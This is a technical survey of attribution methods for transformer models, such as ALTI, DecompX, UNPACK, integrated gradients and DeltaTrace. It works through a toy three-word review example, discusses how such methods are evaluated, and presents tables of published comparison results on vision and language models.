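In the three-word review, we can treat the contributions to the logit as one-number vectors that sum to 0.3.

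| Source | Part | Share by length | ALTI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| class token | +0.5 | 19% | 100% |
| "good" | +1.0 | 37% | 0% |
| "and" | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| "awful" | −1.2 | 44% | 0% |

ALTI gives both words zero, "awful" because it points away from the result and "good" because 1.0 is farther from 0.3 than 0 is. It therefore removes strong support along with the opposition that cancels it. The example is extreme, since the token's own copied vector usually dominates the output in BERT and whole vectors seldom cancel this strongly.

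*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) uses the same measure of closeness to trace connections between a model's components, so its scores also lack a sign.

### ALTI-Logit: signed updates with unsigned mixing

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) recovers a sign by comparing each part with the target instead of with the layer's output. The dot product of T(x_j) with the weight vector of the next token to be explained gives the amount that position j added to or subtracted from that token's logit in that layer.

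A position in a middle layer already holds a mixture of input tokens. ALTI-Logit therefore divides each update among the input tokens according to ALTI's mixing weights. In their example, two positions add 10 and 4 logits, and the word "upon" makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second. Its score is

10 · ½ + 4 · ¼ = 6

The mixing weights have no sign, so every token in a mixture gets the sign of the whole mixture. Suppose the 10 logits came from +15 for "upon" and −5 for another word, and ALTI gave each word a weight of one half. Both would then score +5, which would hide the second word's negative contribution.

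A simpler version leaves out the mixing weights and credits each update to the input token at the same position. On GPT-2 Small, its attributions matched the words that determine the grammar about as well as ALTI-Logit's did. ALTI-Logit did better when those words were far from the prediction, for example when a verb has to agree with a distant subject.

ALTI-Logit also doesn't divide the whole logit among the tokens, because it records what each feed-forward layer adds to the logit directly but doesn't trace that amount back to them. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that, biases aside, the token scores add up to the logit only when the feed-forward contributions are included. If a feed-forward layer contributes most of the logit for an answer, the token scores may explain only a small part of it.

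### DecompX: carrying the vectors to the output

For a text of N tokens, *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) keeps N vectors at every position, one for each input token, and sends them through every layer. The classifier's final weights then turn each vector at the output position into a signed contribution to each class. Rollout-style methods instead reduce the vectors to one number per pair of tokens in every layer, which discards directional information that later layers use.

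Linear layers can process the parts separately, but an activation function can't, because GELU applied to a sum differs from the sum of GELUs. DecompX replaces the function, at each neuron, with the straight line through the origin that gives the correct output for the actual input:

slope = f(z) / z

Each part of z is then multiplied by this slope. Suppose a neuron receives +2 from "good" and −1 from "awful". GELU turns their sum, 1, into 0.84, so the slope is 0.84 and the parts become +1.68 and −0.84, which add up to the correct output. Using the derivative of GELU at 1, which is 1.08, would instead give +2.17 and −1.08, and their sum would be too large.

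If the inputs were +1 and −2 instead, the sum would be −1 and the slope only 0.16. Both parts would nearly vanish, even though "awful" keeps the neuron inactive. Because DecompX adds opposing inputs together before the activation function, it can miss evidence that one word blocked another.

With ReLU, the slope is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, so the line matches the function throughout each region. *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition* (2023) uses this to explain sentiment classifiers and translation models, treating a ReLU transformer as a linear model for each input.

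DecompX also distributes the biases among the tokens, so the scores add up to the whole logit. Apart from the biases, its scores match those of CP-LRP with the 0-rule, provided relevance passes unchanged through the activation functions. Both methods treat the attention weights and the scale of layer normalisation as constants, and both use f(z)/z as the slope of an activation function. This makes every step linear, so carrying the token vectors forward gives the same result as carrying the target's weight vector backward.

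The forward version has the advantage of giving the scores for all classes and all intermediate positions in one pass, but it needs far more memory. For a text of 512 tokens, a BERT-base layer normally holds 512 × 768 numbers, or about 0.4 million. With 512 vectors at each position, it holds about 201 million, which take up 0.8 gigabytes at four bytes each. Inside the feed-forward layer, the vectors are four times as long and take up 3.2 gigabytes. Modarressi and colleagues report that they didn't have the resources to apply the method to GPT-2 and T5.

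For the same reason, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, used DecompX and ALTI only to analyse finished models. They trained text classifiers to give high attribution to words that people had marked as reasons for the label. The score for agreement between top-layer attention and those words rose from 35.6 to 78.6, while DecompX's score stayed at about 58. The classifier had learned to attend to the marked words without relying on them much more, which would not have been visible from the attention weights alone.

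SkipPLUS, which Mehri and colleagues proposed for vision transformers in 2024, adds up the scores from separate layers instead of tracing patches through the whole network. It leaves out the first few layers because their noise degrades the map. Like the version of ALTI-Logit without mixing weights, it assumes that a position in a middle layer still mainly represents its own patch.

### Attention and feed-forward layers as lookups

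UNPACK, the method of Chen and colleagues, also fixes the attention weights and activations, but it carries single numbers backward instead of vectors forward. It treats attention and feed-forward layers as two versions of a lookup, which compares the current vector with a set of keys and adds up stored values according to how well their keys match. The keys and values belong to other positions in the text in attention layers and to neurons in feed-forward layers.

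UNPACK starts with each component's contribution to the target logit and repeats two steps:

1. It divides the component's credit among its entries, according to how far each entry's weighted value points in a chosen direction. For components that write directly to the target, this direction is the target's weight vector. Deeper in the network, it is the component's own output.
2. It divides each entry's credit among the earlier components that produced the entry. In attention, one third goes through the query, one third through the key and one third through the value.

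When the credit reaches the embeddings, each token's total is its signed score.

Including the output's direction in step 1 keeps attention sinks from dominating. In one test on GPT-2 prompts like the one about Alice and Bob, when credit was divided by attention weight alone, the marker at the start of the text received 28.9% of the positive credit and ranked first in 32% of prompts. With the direction included, it received 18.8% and never ranked first.

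But using the component's own output can also reverse a sign. Suppose two entries contribute the vectors (5, −1) and (−1, 2), which add up to (4, 1), and a later layer uses only the second number. The first entry lowered that number and the second raised it. But their dot products with the whole output are 19 and −2, so UNPACK gives positive credit to the entry that lowered the number. DecompX avoids this error because it keeps the full vectors.

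Chen and colleagues argue that their scores follow from two facts about transformers, the lookup form and the additive residual stream. But these facts don't determine the split of credit into equal thirds, and the researchers list the direction in step 1 and the floor on small denominators as further choices. With equal thirds, two thirds of the credit passes through queries and keys, compared with half in AttnLRP and none in CP-LRP.

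A high score also doesn't mean a component matters to the task. Components in the first layer received high credit both on prompts with a repeated name and on control prompts without one. Components that earlier experiments had linked to the task lost much of their credit on the control prompts. So telling the two kinds of component apart required a matching control prompt, which users often don't have.

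### Integrated gradients

All the methods so far explain one run of the model. Integrated gradients, like DeepLIFT, instead compares the actual input with a reference input. Its scores are

R_i = (x_i − x⁰_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂x_i da, with the derivative taken at x⁰ + a · (x − x⁰)

where x⁰ is the reference and S the target score. The integral averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input. The scores add up to S(x) − S(x⁰), whatever happens inside the network.

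In practice, software approximates the integral by computing gradients at a limited number of points and summing them. Ferrando and colleagues used 100 points for BERT, with the mask token's vector as the reference for each word. Most points on the line blend a word's vector with the mask's vector and don't correspond to any text. Arras and colleagues left the method out of their comparison, partly because the reference strongly affects the result and users usually have no known correct answer to help them choose one.

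Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, short for Layer-wise Integrated Gradients, apply the same formula inside a single layer of BERT-base. A layer's output is a vector, so they use its distance from the reference output as the quantity to explain:

S(a) = ‖output(a) − output(0)‖

A positive score means that an incoming token vector moved the layer's output farther from the reference. It doesn't mean support for a class, so these signed scores can't replace the signed contributions in the three-word review. Suzuki and colleagues present LIG as a diagnostic tool and use it to check whether separate scores for attention and the feed-forward layer combine into the scores for the whole layer.

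Agreement was best when they used the output token's own vector as the reference for every incoming token. With this reference, the token's own contribution is zero by definition because it doesn't differ from itself, even though the residual connection makes it one of the most important sources. They suggest two ways to estimate the missing score but leave open which is right.

### DeltaTrace: dividing the change between two runs

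DeltaTrace, from Liang and colleagues, also explains a difference from a reference, but it needs only two forward runs and one backward pass. The target F is the log-probability of a complete response, added up over all its tokens. One run uses the original prompt. The other replaces all the tokens to be explained with the end-of-sequence token and keeps the response fixed. The quantity to divide is

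ΔF = F(original) − F(masked)

Ordinary backpropagation uses derivatives, which describe tiny changes, while masking causes large ones. DeltaTrace replaces each derivative with a secant slope, the slope of the straight line between the values in the two runs. For an activation function f whose input is a₀ in the masked run and a₁ in the original run, the slope is

(f(a₁) − f(a₀)) / (a₁ − a₀)

If a₀ is 0, this is the slope DecompX uses. For linear layers, the slopes are the weights. At a residual connection, the slope passes unchanged to both branches, so no rule for dividing contributions is needed there.

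A product needs more care because both factors may change. For an attention weight p and a value v,

Δ(p · v) = p₀ · Δv + Δp · v₀ + Δp · Δv

The last term, the interaction, belongs to neither factor alone. DeltaTrace gives half of it to each, which turns the equation into

Δ(p · v) = p̄ · Δv + v̄ · Δp

where p̄ and v̄ are the averages of the two runs. Suppose "awful" has an attention weight of 0.4 and a value of −3, while the mask in its place has a weight of 0.2 and a value of +0.5.

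| Quantity | Original | Masked | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| Value | −3 | +0.5 | −1.25 | −3.5 |
| Product | −1.2 | +0.1 | | −1.3 |

The change in value contributes 0.3 × (−3.5) = −1.05, and the change in weight contributes −1.25 × 0.2 = −0.25, for a total of −1.3. Derivatives from the original run would give shares of −1.4 and −0.6, which total −2.0 because they count the interaction of −0.7 twice.

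The equal split averages over the two orders in which the attention weight and the value can change. If the weight changes first, its change is multiplied by the mask's value and contributes +0.1. If the value changes first, the change in weight is multiplied by −3 and contributes −0.6. The average is −0.25, but the sign of the weight's contribution depends on the order.

This rule can split the product of attention weight and value the way either side of the dispute over the softmax does. When the attention weight is the same in both runs, the value gets all of the change, as in CP-LRP. When the weight and the value are both zero in the masked run, each gets half of the product, as in AttnLRP.

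For the softmax itself, Liang and colleagues derive a rule that reproduces the actual change in the weights. If m_j is the slope arriving at weight p_j, the slope for the match is

ℓ_j · (m_j − m̄), where ℓ_j = (p_j,₁ − p_j,₀) / (ln p_j,₁ − ln p_j,₀)

and m̄ is the average of the slopes, weighted by ℓ. Subtracting the average accounts for competition, since a token can gain attention only if others lose it. In the previous section's example with two matches of 10, where a linear approximation predicted an impossible drop in the weight, the secant rule gives the correct one.

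The backward pass gives a slope for each entry of a token's input vector. The token's score is the sum of each slope times the difference between the token's entry and the mask's entry. The scores sum to exactly ΔF, because the slope times the change is ΔF at the output and each rule preserves this total by making the products of slope and change for an operation's inputs sum to the product for its output.

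### How DeltaTrace compares with older reference methods

DeltaTrace extends DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, which also uses secant slopes, to the operations in attention. It therefore has the same limitation. If one word blocks another at a ReLU neuron that outputs zero in both runs, the slope is zero, so neither word gets any score through that neuron.

Secant slopes are numerically safer than ratios of contributions. For a smooth activation function, the secant slope equals the derivative at some point between the two runs, so it stays moderate even when large positive and negative inputs cancel. DeltaTrace therefore doesn't need a floor like UNPACK's.

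Integrated gradients gives the same scores as DeltaTrace for a single product or a single function of one input. The two differ in a deep network because integrated gradients moves all the inputs along a straight line, which makes the activations inside the network follow curved paths, while DeltaTrace uses only the two endpoints of each activation. The scores from both methods sum to the same difference, so the sum can't show which method divides it better.

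### What the choice of mask changes

The scores also depend on how the mask behaves inside the attention layer. Suppose we mask all three words of the review with a token whose value is +0.5, and explain the logit instead of a log-probability. The three masks share the attention equally, so the logit in the masked run is 1.0. In the original run it is 0.3, so the scores have to sum to −0.7. The table gives DeltaTrace's scores for two masks that match the class token's query differently.

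| Word | Mask with a match of 0 | Mask with a match of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | +0.63 | +1.09 |
| "and" | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| "awful" | −1.17 | −1.67 |
| Sum before rounding | −0.70 | −0.70 |

Both masks lead to the same logit when they replace every word, yet the score of "good" differs by almost half a logit. The difference is partly real. If we mask only "awful", a mask with a match of −1 attracts less attention than the other mask and leaves more for "good". By this measure, "awful" lowered the logit by 1.59, compared with 1.34 for the other mask. DeltaTrace's scores differ in the same direction but match neither number, because they divide the joint effect of masking all the words rather than measure the effect of masking one.

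If the model behaves strangely on a prompt made up mostly of end-of-sequence tokens, that behaviour affects the scores. Users can recompute the scores with a different mask to see which signs change, but this requires another complete attribution.

DeltaTrace is practical for long prompts. It processes attention in small blocks and recomputes activations one layer at a time, so its additional memory grows in proportion to the length of the text, while DecompX's grows with the square of the length. The number of arithmetic operations in attention still grows with the square. On 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, Liang and colleagues measured 11.4 seconds in total, or about 0.7 seconds per attribution, and a peak of 18.8 gigabytes of memory, including the model's weights. They also derived rules for Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that stores earlier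 tokens in a running memory. These rules let them apply DeltaTrace to Qwen3.5-9B, which combines such layers with ordinary attention and therefore lacks the complete set of attention matrices that rollout multiplies.

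## How attribution methods are tested

DeltaTrace and integrated gradients can both produce scores that add up exactly to the same difference in output, yet give the same token different scores. A trained transformer doesn't come with a list of true contributions to check these scores against, so researchers test attribution methods indirectly. They remove tokens and see how the output changes, compare the scores with human annotations, or check for properties that a correct explanation should have.

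### Removing tokens in order

The most common test is the perturbation test, also known as pixel flipping or deletion. It ranks the tokens by attribution score, removes them one at a time and records the target score f after each step. Bach and colleagues used the idea on binary images, and *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) later extended it to colour photographs.

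With a good ranking, the target score falls quickly if the most relevant tokens go first and slowly if the least relevant do. The area under either curve is the average over the N steps:

A = (1/N) · Σ_k f(x_k)

where x_k is the input after k removals. Achtibat and colleagues report the area between the two curves, which is the least-relevant-first area minus the most-relevant-first area. A random ranking gets about zero on this measure, because a random order and its reverse are equally likely. Neither area has such a natural zero on its own.

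If removing a word from the three-word review sets its value to zero and leaves the attention weights fixed, each removal subtracts exactly that word's contribution (+1.0 for "good", 0 for "and", −1.2 for "awful") from the logit, which starts at 0.3. The table lists the logit after each removal and the summed gap between the two removal orders.

| Ranking | Most relevant first | Least relevant first | Summed gap |
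|---|---|---|---|
| Signed scores | −0.7, −0.7, 0.5 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Rollout | −0.7, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3, 1.5, 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Signed scores, ranked by absolute value | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3, −0.7, 0.5 | −2.4 |

Both methods remove "good" first. Rollout then removes "awful", which brings the logit back up, while the signed scores leave "awful" until last.

The third row uses the same correct contributions as the first, but the result is worse than random. Ranking by absolute value puts "awful" first, and removing it raises the logit, when a good result requires a fall. The ordering therefore determines whether finding evidence against the target helps or hurts a method's result. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences with end-of-sequence tokens "in descending order of attribution magnitude" and counts a fast fall in probability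 as success. Ordering by magnitude is harmless when scores are never negative, but it would penalize a signed method for finding a strong opposing sentence.

Methods that set negative scores to zero give "and" and "awful" the same score, so the summed gap can range from 2.0 to 4.4 depending on how the software breaks the tie.

The comparison also depends on what we record. If we record only whether the model still classifies the review as positive, the least-relevant-first curves for rollout and the signed scores are identical, because every logit in both curves is above zero.

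### Restoring, pruning and keeping tokens

The activation test starts from an empty input, such as a sentence of placeholders, and restores the highest-scoring tokens first. In the review, restoring "good", "and" and "awful" in turn gives 1.5, 1.5 and 0.3. Achtibat and colleagues point out that adding tokens from most to least relevant passes through the same inputs as removing them from least to most relevant, in reverse. The two tests therefore don't provide independent evidence if they use the same placeholder and output measure.

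Of the two tests that Ali and colleagues used, activation measures a probability, and the removal test, called pruning, measures the squared change in the logits. A squared change counts movement in either direction, so pruning rightly starts with the smallest absolute scores. For the review, the squared changes add up to 1.04 with the signed scores ranked by absolute value and 1.48 with rollout, where lower is better. Ranking the signed scores from lowest to highest instead would remove "awful" first and raise the total to 2.92.

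The choice between these tests can reverse a comparison: on IMDB reviews, GAE did better than rollout at activation and worse at pruning.

Two common measures for text classifiers are comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's confidence when the top-scoring tokens are removed, and sufficiency, the drop when only those tokens remain. Both depend on which tokens are selected, not on how a method ranks the rest. If only one word is selected from the review, rollout and the signed scores get identical results because both rank "good" first. Keeping only "good" also raises the logit from 0.3 to 1.5, so the sufficiency drop is negative, which counts as a good score even though the explanation leaves out the counter-evidence.

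Newer "soft" versions of these tests use the scores themselves, not only a cut-off. This makes methods harder to compare, because the test may remove a different amount of information for a method that spreads its scores widely than for one that concentrates them on a few tokens. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes normalising the results by the expected information loss.

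### Predicting the size and sign of an effect

Perturbation curves depend only on how a method ranks its scores. A method could get the size of every score wrong and still produce the same curves, as long as the order stayed the same.

Leave-one-out tests compare each token's score with the effect of removing that token alone. For the review's deletion effects (+2.20, +0.02 and −1.87), the rank correlation is 1 for the signed contributions and 0.5 for rollout. Liu and colleagues included a version that ignores signs among their older tests. In that version, the correlation is 0.5 for the signed contributions and 1 for rollout.

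Leave-one-out effects are also a questionable standard for long texts, where other words may repeat what the deleted one said.

Infidelity is a stricter measure, which Sarpong and Commey trace to Yeh and colleagues. It removes random sets of tokens (or adds noise) and checks whether the scores predict the change:

infidelity = average of (sum of the removed tokens' scores − actual drop in the target score)²

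If we remove one word at a time from the review and keep the attention weights fixed, the signed contributions have an infidelity of 0 and rollout has an infidelity of 0.84. Most of rollout's error comes from "awful". Rollout's score for this word implies that removing it lowers the logit by 0.20, but removing it raises the logit by 1.2. The comparison is slightly biased against rollout because its scores are not in units of the logit.

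Infidelity tests the sign and size of attribution scores together, but the result depends on which perturbations are used. For any given choice of perturbations, a least-squares formula gives the scores with the lowest possible infidelity, and these scores change with the choice. A low infidelity therefore shows little more than that a method predicts the effects of the chosen kind of perturbation well. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes this dependence explicit by defining faithfulness only relative to a stated family of interventions and a stated tolerance.

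### Comparing scores with human annotations

Localisation tests check whether the high scores fall where people think they should. For images, segmentation tests turn the score map into an outline and measure its overlap with the labelled object. The pointing game checks only whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the object. For text, the reference may be a rationale (words that annotators marked as reasons for a label) or the passage that answers a question. Achtibat and colleagues checked whether the top-scoring token was in the answer and measured how much all the positive scores overlapped with the answer. Background noise lowers the overlap, so a method can reliably find the answer and still score poorly on this measure.

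Large bounding boxes make the pointing game easier than it looks. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ran it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, where a random pixel landed in the object's box about 61% of the time. Grad-CAM got a perfect 1.00 on three networks. On those same networks, the share of the map's total score that fell inside the object's exact outline was between 0.51 and 0.60, compared with 0.18 for a random map. The study also used the absolute value of every map, so strong evidence against the class counted as support for it.

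A more basic fault is that the test assumes the model relies on the same parts of the input that people do. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a correct map fails the test because it highlights the water. A map that only outlines objects would pass. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that their question-answering test makes this assumption, but consider it good enough to show a trend.

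Even a model that relies only on the object might not use all of it. Samek and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 3. An outline of the whole digit matches the annotation perfectly but doesn't explain why the model classified it as a 3 rather than an 8. The explanation is the missing stroke on the left, which lies outside the digit.

One remedy is a protocol by Bastings and colleagues, which Sarpong and Commey recommend for text. Researchers add an artificial shortcut word to the training data, verify that the trained model uses it, and check whether the attribution method ranks it near the top. The right answer is then known from the model's behaviour rather than from human opinion. But the added word is a strong and simple cue, so a method that finds it may still fail on evidence spread over a sentence.

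Grammar offers a more natural test. Arras and colleagues built a set of 29,000 real sentences in which the model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. The target is the logit of the predicted form minus that of the other form, and a good method should point to the verb's subject. They used four measures:

- whether the subject is among the two highest-scoring tokens
- the average of 1 divided by the subject's rank
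- the share of all positive relevance that falls on the subject
- the share of tokens with the expected sign, positive for the subject and zero or negative for every other token

No token has to be masked, so the model's input is only ordinary text. The first three measures mostly agreed within each family of models. On the fourth, nearly all the methods did about as well as random scores or worse. Arras and colleagues conclude that the expectation behind this measure is wrong. This makes sense because other words in a sentence may also indicate whether the verb should be plural.

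The annotations need checking. An earlier version of this benchmark used the first subject in each sentence, even when it belonged to a different verb. With the correct subjects, the rank-based result for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 Small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81. The new labels come from an automatic parser, which also makes some mistakes. Arras and colleagues score only sentences that the model got right, but the model may have reached the right answer without using the subject.

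### Internal checks

Some checks need neither masking nor annotations. The simplest is whether the scores add up to the target score. A large discrepancy shows that relevance was lost or doubled, as happens with gradient × input in layer normalisation. Passing is much less informative, because methods built to conserve relevance pass automatically, including the rule that made "awful" the strongest evidence for a positive review.

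Another check is whether the attribution map changes with the target class. Attention rollout always fails because it doesn't use the target class. A class-specific explanation must pass this check, but passing doesn't show that the maps are right, since scores drawn at random for each class would also pass.

Adebayo and colleagues introduced two checks for attribution methods. One replaces the model's weights with random values, and the other trains the model on shuffled labels. An explanation that stays nearly the same in either case can't depend on what the model learned. Guided Backpropagation failed both checks. Sarpong and Commey stress that passing these checks is necessary but not sufficient.

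Randomised weights also provide a control for perturbation tests. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examines networks that plan delivery routes. In one network, disturbing the highest-scoring location changed the decision in 47% of steps. With random weights, this still happened in 27% of steps, so over half of the apparent success did not depend on training.

Stability tests measure how much an attribution map changes when the input changes slightly. A useless method can score well on them, since a map that never changes is perfectly stable. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, rollout was among the most stable methods but located objects poorly.

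### Masked inputs and replacement values

In a perturbation test, the target score may fall because the masked input is unusual rather than because evidence was lost. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) included random noise in a comparison of image methods to expose this flaw. It concludes that the score falls both because information is lost and because masking leaves isolated pixels.

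A fast initial drop in the model's score can mislead. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), integrated gradients had by far the steepest early decline on two image networks, but its curve then flattened. The review connects this with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool a network. LRP and occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time, did not lead to such inputs.

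The results also depend on the replacement value. The summed gaps of 4.4 and 2.0 for the review assume fixed attention weights. If we delete the words and let the softmax redistribute their weight, the gaps for the same two rankings are 9.1 and 4.2. The order of the methods stays the same here, but in the wafer inspection study described earlier, it reversed when blurring was used instead of blacking out.

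Some replacements also hide less of the image than others. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring over parts of an image. Filling each segment with its own average colour hid less from the model than filling all segments with any single colour. The difference grew as the segments became smaller, because small segments are often nearly uniform. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists choices that affect the results, including the size of the removed regions, what replaces them, and whether the test follows the predicted class or the true one.

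Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- Achtibat and colleagues adopt the area between the curves partly for this reason. If masking lowers the output by the same amount in both orders, the subtraction cancels it. It doesn't cancel damage that depends on the pattern, for example when one order leaves scattered pixels and the other leaves a compact region.
- Liu and colleagues average over three kinds of removal. The average depends less on any one of them, but all three may be unnatural, and it hides cases where they disagree.
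- Filling the gap with plausible content (inpainting) avoids visible artefacts. The filler may restore some of the evidence that the test meant to remove.
- Hooker and colleagues remove the top-scoring features from the whole dataset and train a new model on what is left. Several attribution methods then did little better than random rankings. The new model has seen such inputs, but it may also learn to use other features, so its accuracy says more about the information in the data than about what the original model used. The cost of retraining has kept this test to small experiments.
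- Training the original model on masked inputs avoids this second model, but it isn't an option for a model that somebody else has already trained.

Even with these remedies, a test may not single out one explanation. In the route-planning study, disturbing the top-scoring location changed the decision at rates within 0.02 of each other for three methods, yet the methods highlighted different groups of features. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* therefore reports faithfulness separately from what the explanations emphasise.

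Different tests can also give conflicting results. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another. Most of these tests don't detect when a method gives an individual token the wrong sign, so Liu and colleagues added their faithfulness violation test.

### Unequal tuning

Many methods have settings, and researchers usually know their own method best, so comparisons can favor it. Achtibat and colleagues tuned the competing methods more carefully than most. They searched for good settings for SmoothGrad, two rollout methods and AtMan, which suppresses attention to each token in turn. They also added the γ-rule to CP-LRP in vision transformers, which closed nearly all of its gap to AttnLRP. If they had compared AttnLRP only with the original CP-LRP, the gain would have seemed to come from AttnLRP's attention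 rules, when it comes almost entirely from the linear layers.

Outside a benchmark, users have no correct answers to tune a method against. A method that needs tuning to do well may therefore do worse in ordinary use than in its published results.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that any attribution study should report, including at least one randomisation check, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. For comparing signed methods with rollout and LRP on transformers, these points matter most:

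- All methods explain the same target score, such as the logit of the predicted class or the difference between two logits, on the same inputs. If a method returns invalid numbers for some inputs, the paper gives their number and drops them for every method.
- All methods use the same ordering, and it suits the measure: signed order for a rise or fall in the target score, absolute order for a change in either direction. The paper explains how it breaks ties.
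- Tokens or patches of the same size go in each step, with the same replacement. Results for a second replacement show whether the ranking of the methods depends on it.
- The paper states the LRP rule for every operation, including the softmax, products, normalisation and residual connections. "AttnLRP" alone isn't enough, because its software falls back on generic rules for types of attention that it doesn't cover. Nishankar and colleagues left those cells of their table empty for six of the seven transformers they tested.
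- Every method with settings gets a comparable search, on data that the final test doesn't use.
- The results include their spread. Achtibat and colleagues used 3,200 images to bring the standard error below 1% of the mean, and Su and Luo averaged over five random seeds and tested the differences for significance. Nishankar and colleagues used one seed. A small standard error covers only the sampling of inputs or seeds, so a result can be precise and still change with the replacement value.

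## What the published comparisons found

Most comparisons of attention rollout, LRP and signed attribution come from papers that introduce a new method, and the new method usually scores best. The results for the older methods are often more informative, because whoever ran the test had less reason to favour one of them over another. Scores can't be compared across papers, since some report accuracy and others a logit or a probability.

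### Vision transformers in 2021

Chefer and colleagues compared six methods on ViT-Base, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They masked 10% to 90% of the pixels and averaged the model's accuracy. In a second test, they measured how well the maps overlapped with the outlines of objects in 4,276 images.

| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Gap between the two | Overlap with the object (mIoU) |
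|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 | 37.13 | 61.95 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 33.05 | 55.42 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 30.85 | 57.94 |
| Last-layer attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 21.56 | 46.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 7.46 | 40.82 |
| LRP | 41.94 | 43.49 | 1.55 | 32.89 |

A random order would give a gap of about zero, so LRP hardly did better than chance. Rollout came fairly close to the best method. Partial LRP, which uses only the relevance of the last layer's attention, beat rollout on two of the three measures.

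LRP's poor result is weak evidence about later LRP methods. The tested version propagated relevance all the way to the pixels with a rule that counts only positive inputs with positive weights, so it ignores a vision transformer's many negative activations. Its maps also barely depended on the class, as expected from Sixt and colleagues' result on such rules. When Chefer and colleagues explained the correct class instead of the predicted one, LRP's two scores changed by at most 0.01.

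### Text and graph classifiers in 2022

Ali and colleagues tested CP-LRP, which treats attention weights and normalisation factors as constants, on nine datasets. Seven contain text, with two sets of film reviews, three of tweets and two of dialogue. In the other two, a graph transformer classifies molecules (BACE) and handwritten digits divided into small regions (MNIST). The table shows the results for restoring the most relevant tokens first (higher is better) and for removing the least relevant first (lower is better).

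| Dataset | Restoring: rollout | Restoring: GAE | Restoring: CP-LRP | Removing: rollout | Removing: GAE | Removing: CP-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 0.738 | 0.872 | 0.939 | 1.04 | 1.63 | 0.65 |
| SST-2 reviews | 0.713 | 0.821 | 0.908 | 2.43 | 2.26 | 1.56 |
| Tweets, emotion | 0.554 | 0.675 | 0.750 | 2.85 | 2.21 | 1.47 |
| Tweets, hate | 0.659 | 0.762 | 0.838 | 6.55 | 7.40 | 4.88 |
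| Tweets, sentiment | 0.520 | 0.611 | 0.713 | 1.71 | 1.61 | 1.23 |
| Meld-S dialogue | 0.489 | 0.548 | 0.635 | 1.53 | 1.56 | 1.48 |
| Semaine dialogue | 0.441 | 0.532 | 0.606 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.08 |
| BACE molecules | 0.653 | 0.675 | 0.707 | 1.77 | 1.66 | 1.61 |
| MNIST digits | 0.358 | 0.426 | 0.948 | 115.2 | 59.81 | 17.49 |

CP-LRP came first on every dataset in both tests, though its lead on Meld-S was tiny when tokens were removed. GAE, which weights attention by its gradient, beat rollout on all nine datasets in the first test and on six in the second.

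CP-LRP's new rules account for only part of its lead over GAE. Uncorrected gradient × input also beat GAE on six of the nine datasets when tokens were restored. On IMDB, it scored 0.920, so the new rules added only 0.019 of CP-LRP's 0.067 lead over GAE.

On the digits, rollout scored 0.358, much worse than the last layer's attention alone (0.862) and barely better than a random order (0.324). In the removal test, rollout did worse than random (115.2 against 69.82). Multiplying the layers together lost nearly all the useful information in the last layer.

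### Large language models in 2024

Achtibat and colleagues extended the comparison to language models with billions of parameters. The first three columns below give the area between the two removal curves, and the last two give the share of questions where the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7B, IMDB | LLaMA 2-7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, questions | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
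|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| GAE | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP, ε-rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
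| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Rollout did worse than random on LLaMA 2. Removing the tokens it ranked highest hurt the predictions less than removing the ones it ranked lowest. Its bias toward early tokens probably explains this, especially on Wikipedia, where the model predicts the next word and nearby words matter a lot. Poor settings are a less likely cause, since Achtibat and colleagues tuned rollout.

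GAE beat the ε-rule version of CP-LRP in four of the five columns, the opposite of the 2022 result. The choice of models may partly explain this, since LLaMA 2 and Mixtral contain gated layers and CP-LRP had no rule of its own for them.

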